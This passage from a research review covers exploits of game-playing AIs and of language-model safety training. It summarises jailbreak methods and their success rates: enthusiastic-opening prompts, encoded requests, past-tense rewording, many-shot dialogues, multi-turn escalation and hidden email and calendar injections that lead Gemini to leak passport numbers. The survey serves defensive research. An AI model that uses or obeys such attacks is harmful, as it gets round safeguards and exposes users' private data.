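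Brockman thought Five could learn to deal with invisibility, but that more training would not change its scripted parts, such as the hand-written rules for the order in which heroes bought items. OpenAI had decided to retire Five as a competitor, so nobody found out whether training on the ten-win strategy would have stopped it from working. A later agent, Rerun, which OpenAI trained from scratch, won over 98% of its games against Five. But no one appears to have tested Rerun against the strategy, and a program can beat its predecessor and still have a weakness that the predecessor never exploited.

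### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, while seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. DeepMind used a different agent in every game, so a player who found a tactic that nearly worked could not try it again on the same agent.

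These agents could see everything visible to their units across the whole map at once, while people have to move a camera. DeepMind then trained a version that also had to use a camera, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition match in January 2019. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), the agent relied on massed Stalkers, one type of unit, while MaNa scouted carefully and built an overpowering army of Immortals, another type.

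DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the version that lost to MaNa as a prototype that had trained for only seven days, although the company had internally rated it well above MaNa. One game shows that MaNa found a good answer to one army, which is weaker evidence of an exploit than ten wins with one strategy.

### Exploitability and the limits of self-play

Game theorists measure the worst case directly. A best response to a player is the strategy that wins most often against that player. If the game gives both sides equal chances, a player's exploitability is

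exploitability = (win rate of the best response) − 50%.

A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 50 points, because paper wins every time. Choosing among the three options at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero, because no opposing strategy can do better than break even on average. Two players are at a Nash equilibrium when neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium strategies have zero exploitability.

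A successful attack shows the minimum exploitability of the system it beats. The first cyclic attacker won 97% of its games, so that version of KataGo had an exploitability of at least 47 points. A high average win rate doesn't rule out high exploitability. A player that beats 999 strategies and always loses to the thousandth wins 99.9% of its games against the whole set, yet is as exploitable as someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

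Self-play leaves weaknesses because some strategies rarely or never come up in training, like the ring fights in Go. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so it learns to avoid aircraft before it learns to use them well. Because it trains against copies of itself, it never faces a skilled air attack.

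A program that trains against itself can also forget how to beat its earlier versions. DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar* (October 2019) again uses rock-paper-scissors as the example. A program that favours rock learns to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the last, but the program makes no overall progress.

### How the league worked

Fictitious self-play, an older remedy for forgetting, trains a program equally against all its past versions. But if only one of those versions always beats the program, it appears in so few games that the program can do well overall without learning to beat it. DeepMind's league made such opponents appear more often and trained other agents to look for new ways to beat the program.

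DeepMind began by training agents to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three playable races, then tried to learn to beat everyone. As training went on, the system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as permanent opponents, almost 900 in all. Vinyals and colleagues gave each main agent three kinds of game:

- 35% were self-play against the current main agents.
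- 50% were against frozen players from the whole league, with the hardest ones appearing most often.
- 15% were against old main agents that it had forgotten how to beat and past exploiters. If there were none, it played more self-play instead.

To pick the hardest opponents more often, the system gave each frozen player a weight of (1 − x)^p, where x is the main agent's win rate against that player and a higher p favours difficult players more strongly. Suppose the agent beats each of 99 old players 90% of the time and always loses to a 100th. With p = 2, the 99 players each have a weight of 0.01, or 0.99 together, and the 100th has a weight of 1. The agent then plays about half of these games against the 100th player, compared with 1% under fictitious self-play.

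Two kinds of exploiter supplied new opponents. The three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and when they rarely won, they practised against older versions of those agents. Once one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the system added a frozen copy of it to the league. The system then reset the exploiter to its starting state, which imitated human play, so that it would look for a new weakness. Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat every player in the league, and the system sometimes reset them too. An exploiter didn't need to be good at StarCraft in general, so it could specialise in one weakness.

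Nine of the twelve learning agents looked for weaknesses. Each of the twelve trained for 44 days on the same amount of hardware, so the search for weaknesses used three-quarters of the total.

### What the exploiters added

DeepMind tested the league's parts in shorter training runs with one map and one race. The Elo rating in the table rises as the main agents win more often against a fixed set of test opponents. The other measure is one league's expected result against another when both use their best mixture of players, so a higher score means the league is harder to exploit.

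| Agents in the league | Main agents' rating | Score for the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter clearly helped. But both measures use only opponents from DeepMind's own training, so a weakness that none of those opponents exploited would not lower either score.

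A separate test shows why average strength can mislead. Agents trained only by self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also trained against past versions. But their lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other group.

The league also relied on people for much of its variety. Without any human games, the rating fell from 1,540 to 149.

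The final version of AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games on the official online server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how exploitable it was when opponents played it repeatedly. MaNa said of the new version that "as a pro, I can still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

### What a population method has to find

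League training is related to an earlier and more general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO starts with a few players and records in a table how often each beats the others. From this table it calculates an equilibrium, a mixture of the existing players that none of them can beat on average. It then trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the table and repeats until no new player can beat the mixture.

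In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO might start with a player that always chooses rock. The best response is paper, which beats rock, so the next mixture is all paper. The best response to that is scissors. With all three players in the table, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no strategy beats it on average.

If the game is finite and every new player is an exact best response, this process ends with a mixture of players that no opponent can exploit. In Dota 2 or StarCraft II, a neural network learning by trial and error can only approximate a best response. Before training can fix a weakness, one of these networks must find a strategy that exploits it, even if that strategy works badly until the network has nearly mastered it. The other players must then learn a defence that also covers the strategy's variants. In KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence, the attackers found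 winning strategies, but the defence still failed against the next attack that used a ring of stones.

AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters weren't good enough at finding the remaining weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a 2023 follow-up, partly supports the second reading. Its exploiters, each trained with a specified goal, were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league.

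### Which weaknesses went away

| Weakness that people found | Developers' response | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A tester's consistent wins against the one-on-one bot | More randomised training | The tester began to lose |
| Early magic wand | Added to training | 18 straight wins over professionals, but no reported test of the wand |
| Three exploits from the public event | No reported repair | No reported retest |
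| Avoiding fights and using invisibility against OpenAI Five | OpenAI retired Five | No reported retest |
| Immortals against AlphaStar's Stalkers | New league with exploiters | Strong results against anonymous opponents, but no reported test of this strategy |

Only the tester's wins clearly stopped after a repair, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account what the tester was doing or whether other people could still win that way. We can't tell from the remaining cases whether exploits found by people usually survive retraining, because the developers moved on before anyone checked.

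*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) presents MAESTRO, a method that trains a program against a population of opponents, pairing them with the settings in which the program falls furthest short of what it could achieve. Another method in the thesis, MADRID, looks for weaknesses in a finished program. Applied to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football, MADRID divided the pitch into 160 areas and searched each one for match situations in which TiZero did much worse than a reference player.

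Such a search could give a population the varied failures that ordinary self-play misses. But there seems to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers started with an exploit that people had found, trained a program against a varied population, and then let people try to beat the program again.

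## Why training on known attacks misses their variants

AlphaStar's league and KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence both trained a program against the most damaging opponents its developers could produce. Researchers express the aim of such training as a formula that no developer can compute exactly. The shortcuts developers take help explain why a fix can stop one attack and miss its variants.

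### The objective and its shortcuts

The standard formula comes from a 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. In the version that Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) use in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, the developer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For an image classifier, x is a photograph and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to x, chosen from the set Δ of changes the developer wants the system to withstand, such as shifting each pixel value by up to 16 of its 256 levels. The loss L is higher when the system's answer is worse, so the inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change. E averages that loss over pairs (x, y) drawn from q, the distribution of inputs the system will meet. Training adjusts the system's parameters θ to minimize this average.

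For a language model, x is a prompt and y is a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues use a loss that grows as the model becomes more likely to give that answer and less likely to refuse. In their training, δ changes the numbers that represent words inside the model, because searching over those numbers takes much less computation than searching over actual wordings.

In practice, every part of the formula has to be approximated. Nobody can check every change in Δ, so training uses the worst one that a search program finds. Δ contains only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to include. Since nobody knows q, the developer averages over a finite collection of examples. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on improving the search and have neglected the examples. A harmful request in another language or tense is a different prompt rather than a small change to one in the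 collection, and the collection may contain nothing like it.

Even an exact solution could leave rare weaknesses, like KataGo's with rings, because the formula averages over inputs while an attacker chooses them.

### A better search within the same limits

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) showed that the protection gained by training on attacks depends heavily on the search used to find them. The researchers trained a network to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, and replaced half the images in each training batch with attacked versions. The attack calculated in a single step which way to change each pixel to favor the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, then changed every pixel by the maximum amount allowed. They varied this maximum at random because a network trained on one value resisted only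 that value.

They then tried iterative attacks, which stayed within the same total allowance but moved each pixel one level at a time and recalculated the direction after every move. The table shows how often the network's first choice was correct when the allowance was 16 levels, which gave the iterative attacks 20 moves.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Training on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
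| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step toward the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, toward the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network recovered nearly all its accuracy against the attack it had trained on, but its accuracy against the iterative attacks rose by less than one percentage point or fell slightly. The limits on the attacker hadn't changed, so the developers had chosen a reasonable Δ but failed to find the worst points in it.

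In another experiment, the one-step attack used each image's correct label, and the trained network classified attacked images more accurately than untouched ones. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the attack altered pixels so predictably that the network had learned to read the label from the alterations. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, which are less predictable. They also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computing and brought no benefit.

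### Conflicting aims and uneven coverage

Chatbot safety training has to cover a much less orderly set of attacks. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why the training fails.

One weakness is that a chatbot's training objectives can compete. Developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. For instance, the prompt may ask the model to open its answer enthusiastically. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless, and then tends to answer the request because refusals rarely follow enthusiastic openings in its training text. GPT-4 answered 22% of harmful requests under this attack, compared with 6% when the prompt asked for a neutral greeting.

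The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a far wider range of text before safety training than during it, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into a standard computer encoding that looks like random letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read the encoding and answered 34% of the requests.

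Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. It even refused a harmless request in the same role play. But for each of 32 harmful requests, at least one of the study's other attacks worked. On 317 new requests, the three best attacks together succeeded against Claude 99% of the time and against GPT-4 96% of the time. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate, so these rates overstate the practical harm.

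They argue that larger models alone won't remove either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, so a larger model trained with the same aims has the same conflict. A larger model also understands more forms of request, which gives safety training more to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the smaller model in the study, usually couldn't make sense of the encoded requests and answered only 3% of them. Some weaknesses did shrink in the larger model, as the role-play attacks worked less well on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

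Developers have since done much more than build larger models, and the simplest attacks of both kinds have become much less effective. Besides the resistance to static disguises described earlier, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found Anthropic's 2026 models notably resistant to misleading framing, although newer versions were not always more robust than their predecessors.

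### Requests in the past tense

Safety training can also miss requests that are very similar to those it covers. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used a language model to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people had done such things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests. It answered 57% when given one rewriting per request, and 88% at least once when given up to 20. Under a stricter judge model, the last figure was 65%. Future-tense versions worked less often, perhaps because models treat past-tense requests as questions about history.

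The results also show that a newer model can resist an older attack but fail against a simpler one. Strings of tokens that a search program had tuned on another model worked for 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% against GPT-4o, while rewording requests in the past tense worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The past tense also worked for 98% of requests against R2D2, an open-weight model whose developers had trained it against such tuned strings. It worked for 84% against OpenAI's o1-mini and 78% against o1-preview, which reason at length before answering, although their answers tended to be less specific.

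Once the researchers knew about the weakness, they could easily repair it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, then tested it on the other half.

| Share of refusals in the extra training | Past-tense requests answered | Harmless borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
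| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair also worked on new requests in the past tense, so the model had learned more than the specific sentences it was trained to refuse. But it also refused many more harmless requests than before, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't test whether it had become more resistant to other kinds of rewording.

The evidence on later models is mixed. Hu and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that language models remained vulnerable to requests put in the past tense or translated, but their experiments used two fairly small open-weight models. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that an adaptive attack built on past-tense rewording succeeded on most requests against recent image generators from Google and OpenAI. Judging by how well they resist other static disguises, Anthropic's 2026 chatbots would probably resist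 a simple change of tense.

Hu and colleagues tried to supply such variants before attackers used them. They worked backward from harmful answers to prompts, using a diffusion language model because it can fill in a missing prompt as well as a missing answer. For each harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 most effective and trained models on those. These models resisted a range of attacks considerably better than models trained on fixed collections of prompts.

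They also proved that the average loss on generated prompts differs from the true average by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the generated prompts differ from real ones. This bound gives developers a good reason to improve the generator, but they can't use it to determine how safe their system is, because nobody can measure ε for attacks people haven't invented yet.

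### The number of examples in a prompt

In many-shot jailbreaking, the variant is a longer version of the same attack. The attacker fills the prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, then adds the real request. Language models can pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning, and here the pattern is answering harmful requests. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

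The effect of adding examples followed a power law:

average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K.

P is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, and n is the number of examples. −log P measures the model's resistance, which is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as that answer becomes less likely. C sets the initial level of resistance, α determines how quickly it falls as examples accumulate, and K is the level below which it never falls. If K is zero, resistance plotted against n with logarithmic scales on both axes is a straight line. Changing C moves the line up or down, and changing α changes its slope.

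Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but didn't reduce the exponent. Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically to respond harmlessly to the attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, and tested some of these models on prompts with up to 30. The intercept rose again, and the exponent hardly changed.

As a made-up example, suppose that C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and that all requests are equally difficult. The table gives the probability of a harmful answer before training, after training that doubles C, and after training that halves α instead.

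| Examples in the prompt | Before training | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

In a test with one example, doubling C makes a harmful answer about 3,000 times less likely, while halving α appears to do nothing. But an attacker who previously needed 64 examples for a 37% chance of a harmful answer needs 256 after C is doubled and 4,096 after α is halved.

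More generally, multiplying C by r multiplies the number of examples needed by r^(1/α). If α were only 0.1, doubling C would mean the attacker needed about 1,000 times as many examples, which might not fit in the prompt. Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept may be enough for models with limited prompt lengths. But they found that an attacker can lower the line again by combining the attack with another jailbreak, and that larger models tended to have larger exponents.

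A written warning reduced the attack's success far more than the team's training did. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests in one category. Adding text before and after the prompt to caution the model against jailbreaks cut this to 2%, while putting examples of refusals before the prompt cut it only to 54%. The team left the warning's effect on ordinary use to later research.

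Later work suggests that training can change the slope too. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on about 4,000 examples that included much longer attacks, some with more than 60 invented exchanges. They also tested removing from the user's text the markers that show who is speaking. The slope became much flatter on all four test sets and disappeared on some. The training nearly eliminated harmful answers to attacks with up to 48 exchanges, and the model refused fewer harmless requests than before.

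Training on longer attacks may explain why this result differs from the earlier one. The tests stopped near the model's limit on prompt length, so they provide little evidence about models that accept hundreds of thousands of words. On one test set, the attack still grew somewhat more effective as examples were added, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that it would begin to work again at about 256 examples, in a prompt four times longer than the model could take.

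### Adversarial training of Gemini

Google DeepMind tested adversarial training on Gemini, a commercial model, using both the old attacks and new ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in emails and calendar invitations, telling Gemini to send the attacker private information, such as a passport number. Search programs wrote the instructions and refined them through repeated trials. Some could produce a highly successful instruction against an undefended Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

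While developing Gemini 2.5, the team generated thousands of successful injections in varied conversations. They paired each one with a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and trained the model on the pairs. They then tested 1,799 prompts containing injections that the search programs had developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

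When the team ran the search programs again, this time against Gemini 2.5, much of the apparent gain disappeared. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each program's best text extracted a passport number.

| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
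| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Beam Search builds strings of random-looking tokens, and the training almost eliminated its successes. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary language, and their attacks proved much harder to defend against. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The gains against two of the programs carried over to the calendar tool, but TAP's success there barely fell.

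The strongest attack, TAP, showed no sign of becoming harder to develop. It used 2,160 queries to find its best text in each scenario on Gemini 2.5, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset some of the training's benefit, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

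All three search programs had also supplied training examples. The new injections were therefore variants from known sources, so the results can't show how the model would do against a different kind of attack. Shi and colleagues say that any protection against unknown attacks is unquantifiable. They also write that without the second round of attacks, they would have overestimated how robust Gemini 2.5 is.

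A warning against revealing private information, inserted after the email or invitation, helped here as well. In the calendar scenario, it limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. A description of prompt injection with examples, placed before the retrieved material, helped much less. Position seems to matter. The successful warning against many-shot attacks also came partly at the end of the prompt, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that one safe example placed there substantially reduced the attacks' success.

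Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may work better in their simple test, where the attacker needs only one extra action from the model, than against more complicated attacks. It could also interfere when a user does want to share private information. The adversarial training itself did not noticeably reduce the model's general ability. All these tests used the model without the other safeguards in Google's products.

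### Whether some exploit must always exist

In these experiments, developers kept missing variants. That doesn't prove there will always be another one to find. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove something close to that. They treat a language model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component P− and a well-behaved component P+:

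P = w × P− + (1 − w) × P+.

The weight w is the share of bad behaviour before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training can make w tiny, but the theorem assumes it stays above zero. It also assumes that P− keeps behaving badly after any prompt, and that text from P− remains distinguishable from text that P+ would produce. β measures this difference as the smallest average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which each new sentence from P− is more likely under P− than under P+.

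If these assumptions hold, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as P−. The prompt needs at most about

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences, where ε is the remaining difference in behaviour. The proof resembles updating on evidence. Each sentence typical of P− multiplies the odds in favour of P− by roughly e^β, so the odds grow exponentially with the length of the prompt and eventually overcome any positive starting weight.

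Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Llama models that log(1/w) could be between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log(1/w) = 20, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough to bring it out. Training that made w a thousand times smaller would raise that number by only one or two.

The researchers tested the idea by training a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly, then feeding its sentences to the normal chat version. The chat version shifted toward bad behaviour after about three sentences, close to the prediction. The copy was a stand-in for the real P−, which they had no way to extract from the model. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of prompt can work, but it doesn't confirm that the model is a mixture of the required kind.

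The assumption that the components remain distinguishable may also fail for a well-trained chatbot. If P+ has learned to refuse when a user's text is harmful, more harmful text isn't necessarily evidence for P−. Ackerman and Panickssery's training may have worked roughly this way, since it taught the model to refuse after a long run of harmful examples.

The theorem also doesn't cover filters outside the model, or guarantee that a prompt will fit within the maximum length. It concerns how badly a model behaves, so a model could meet its conditions by being abusive without giving a criminal accurate help. The prompt it guarantees may have nothing in common with an exploit developers have already fixed.

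In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation of why adversarial inputs are so plentiful. They studied networks that classify small images, each made up of 3,072 numbers. For each class, such as cats, they sampled images that a network assigned to the class with more than 90% confidence, and estimated how many dimensions the set of such images occupies. The estimate was about 3,060 for a standard network, whereas natural photographs of a class occupy only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure.

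If every dimension allowed ten distinguishable steps, a set with 20 dimensions would contain 10^20 images and one with 3,060 would contain 10^3,060. A set that large passes close to almost every possible image, so a small change is usually enough to make the network confidently classify a picture of a dog as a cat. In a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rises to the maximum. Training on individual adversarial images could remove many of them and still leave the set almost as large.

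Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 networks and found, as they had predicted, that those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. This is a correlation, and some other property of the networks could explain both the lower dimension and the robustness. Their sampling also started from random noise, which is spread across all the dimensions, and stopped as soon as the network was confident enough. The dimension estimates may therefore partly reflect the starting images, although it is still revealing that noise needs so little adjustment to make the network confident.

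The evidence comes entirely from image classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, so it may not carry over to language models. It also doesn't show that the problem is permanent. Even the most robust networks had far too many dimensions overall, but for a few classes the number came close to that of natural images. In those classes, what the network recognized as the class began to match what people see.

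## Human attackers against hardened language models

Wolf and colleagues' theorem suggests that a trained model will still have exploits, but it gives little idea how long a person would need to find one. Several experiments have measured this with paid attackers or volunteers. The earliest, from 2021 and 2022, used models far weaker than today's. These experiments are still useful as history because they come close to a full cycle, in which people attack a model, researchers retrain it on those attacks, and people attack it again.

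### The first cycles of attack and retraining

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Redwood then timed contractors as they looked for injuries that the classifier would let through.

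The team trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. They then added 1,492 excerpts from the contractors' attacks, 12,514 machine paraphrases of such attacks, and 4,904 excerpts that contractors wrote with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find one failure.

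| | Original classifier | After all the adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to beat the classifier, with or without the attack software. But a contractor with the software beat the retrained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than a contractor without it had needed to beat the original, so the software cancelled most of the gain from retraining.

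The final classifier resisted examples that contractors had written against earlier classifiers, but examples written against the final one worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of its remaining weaknesses were therefore old ones that the training had missed, as the gift attack in Go probably was.

These times depend on how the contractors worked. Their successes against the retrained classifier tended to be borderline, such as a sentence that only hinted at an earlier death. When the researchers used the same tool with their own tactics, they found more blatant failures. On the other hand, the contractors only had to push the classifier's score below 5%. The attacks would have been harder in actual use, where the researchers would have blocked anything above about 0.2%.

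In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of attacks, retraining their model after each one. The model read a paragraph and judged whether a given sentence followed from it. A wrong answer here is an ordinary mistake and not a jailbreak, but the attackers' job was similar. Crowdworkers wrote 550 sentences per round about the same ten paragraphs and earned a bonus when a sentence fooled the model and other people agreed on the correct answer. A second group of workers attacked a model that was never retrained, and a third wrote sentences without seeing any model's answers.

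The share of sentences that fooled the retrained model fell over the rounds, while the share that fooled the unchanged model stayed roughly constant. The workers facing the retrained model wrote longer and more complicated sentences as it improved, and some of their sentences still fooled it in the last round, when it had about 700 training examples for each paragraph. On a separate test written by experts, it scored 84.4% and people scored 93.2%.

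Attacks were still better training material than ordinary sentences in the end. The final model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on sentences that workers had written without a model to attack. In each of the first four rounds, however, the ordinary sentences had produced the more accurate model, so a developer who stopped after two or three rounds could have concluded that adversarial training was a waste of money.

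The attacks also remained somewhat useful as training data when the team switched models. A newer model with a different design rose from 69.1% to 85.8% after training on them, compared with 83.1% after training on the ordinary sentences. But Wallace and colleagues found that 20 rounds of attacks had not clearly improved the original model's results on two existing collections of sentences about other texts. The model had become better at questions about these ten paragraphs, but apparently not at the general skill.

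### Attacks on early chatbots

At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 American crowdworkers to get chatbots to write harmful or offensive text. The workers made 38,961 attempts against models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model set up to hold a conversation
- the same model with examples of good behaviour in its prompt
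- a version that drafted 16 answers and offered only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful
- a version trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the scoring model rated highly

The scoring model was trained on workers' judgements of which of two answers was more harmful, collected during 17,739 attempted attacks on the largest chatbot with the example prompt.

In the scoring model's ratings, the chatbots trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other versions. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size for any version. The scoring model's result is weaker than it looks, because the reinforcement learning had trained those chatbots to do well on the same score. The attackers' ratings were also unreliable, since reviewers who read 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed about whether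 an attack had succeeded.

The study gave early evidence that a defence can improve a model's results on fixed tests without making it harder for people to attack. Anthropic had previously found that putting examples of good behaviour in the prompt made models less toxic on standard tests, but in this study people found the prompted chatbots about as easy to attack as the plain ones. The version that discarded its worst drafts was the hardest to attack, though partly because it gave evasive answers.

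Crowdworkers made nearly 39,000 attempts but also missed at least one whole family of exploits. Anthropic's own staff found that they could make a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning misbehave by asking it to play a malevolent character, an attack that was absent from the crowdworkers' data. About 50 workers had produced 80% of the attacks, and some of them had reused one template many times because they were paid by the task. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play attacks suggests that Anthropic later trained against them.

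### Conversations against defences that had passed automated tests

By 2024, several published defences stopped nearly all of the standard automated attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four of these defences against human attackers. The attackers were professional red-teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. They used an ordinary chat window with no limit on the number of turns, and had 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. Up to three attackers worked on each request without seeing one another's attempts. Reviewers and another language model checked each success.

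Each of the four defences protected a version of Llama 3 8B. RR, also known as Circuit Breakers, and the related commercial model CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. LAT trains the model against disturbances to that internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. The automated column counts a request as broken if any of six attack programs succeeded.

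| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | People | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (Circuit Breakers) | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0% in its developers' tests | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

The study's headline result is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks had broken less than 10% of the time. This is accurate for CYGNET, and for LAT if each automated attack is counted separately. People succeeded less often than that against RR, and automated attacks could already break DERTA.

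Automated tests also ranked the defences differently than human attacks did. CYGNET had the best automated result, but people broke it more often than they broke RR.

We can't tell how much of the difference comes from human skill. The programs had a single turn, while about 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one. Many of those attacks escalated gradually through steps that looked harmless on their own. A program allowed several turns might have closed part of the gap. However, two of the programs had an advantage over the people because they could inspect the model's internal workings.

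Li and colleagues released 537 conversations in which the attack succeeded, containing 2,912 prompts, so that developers could train and test against them. Disguising the request and escalating gradually both worked against all four defences, as did some direct requests.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, whose 2025 study is in the programme of the 2026 USENIX Security conference, attacked a wider range of defences. Besides the search program described earlier, they used two other kinds of program and a large group of people. All of them kept revising their most promising attempts:

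- The gradient method uses the model's internal workings to calculate which changes of token would make the attack more effective.
- The reinforcement learning method trains a language model to write attacks. For each target it made 32 separate runs of five attempts, and the training rewarded whatever had worked best.
- The search method has a language model rewrite earlier attempts while a second model grades them, for up to 800 queries.
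- More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they expected to work best against each defence, so most defences didn't face all four. The table gives the best automated result they highlight for each one.

| How the defence works | Attack success |
|---|---|
| More careful wording of the model's instructions | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
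| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, Meta SecAlign 96% |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor about 90% or more, PIGuard 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel above 80% |

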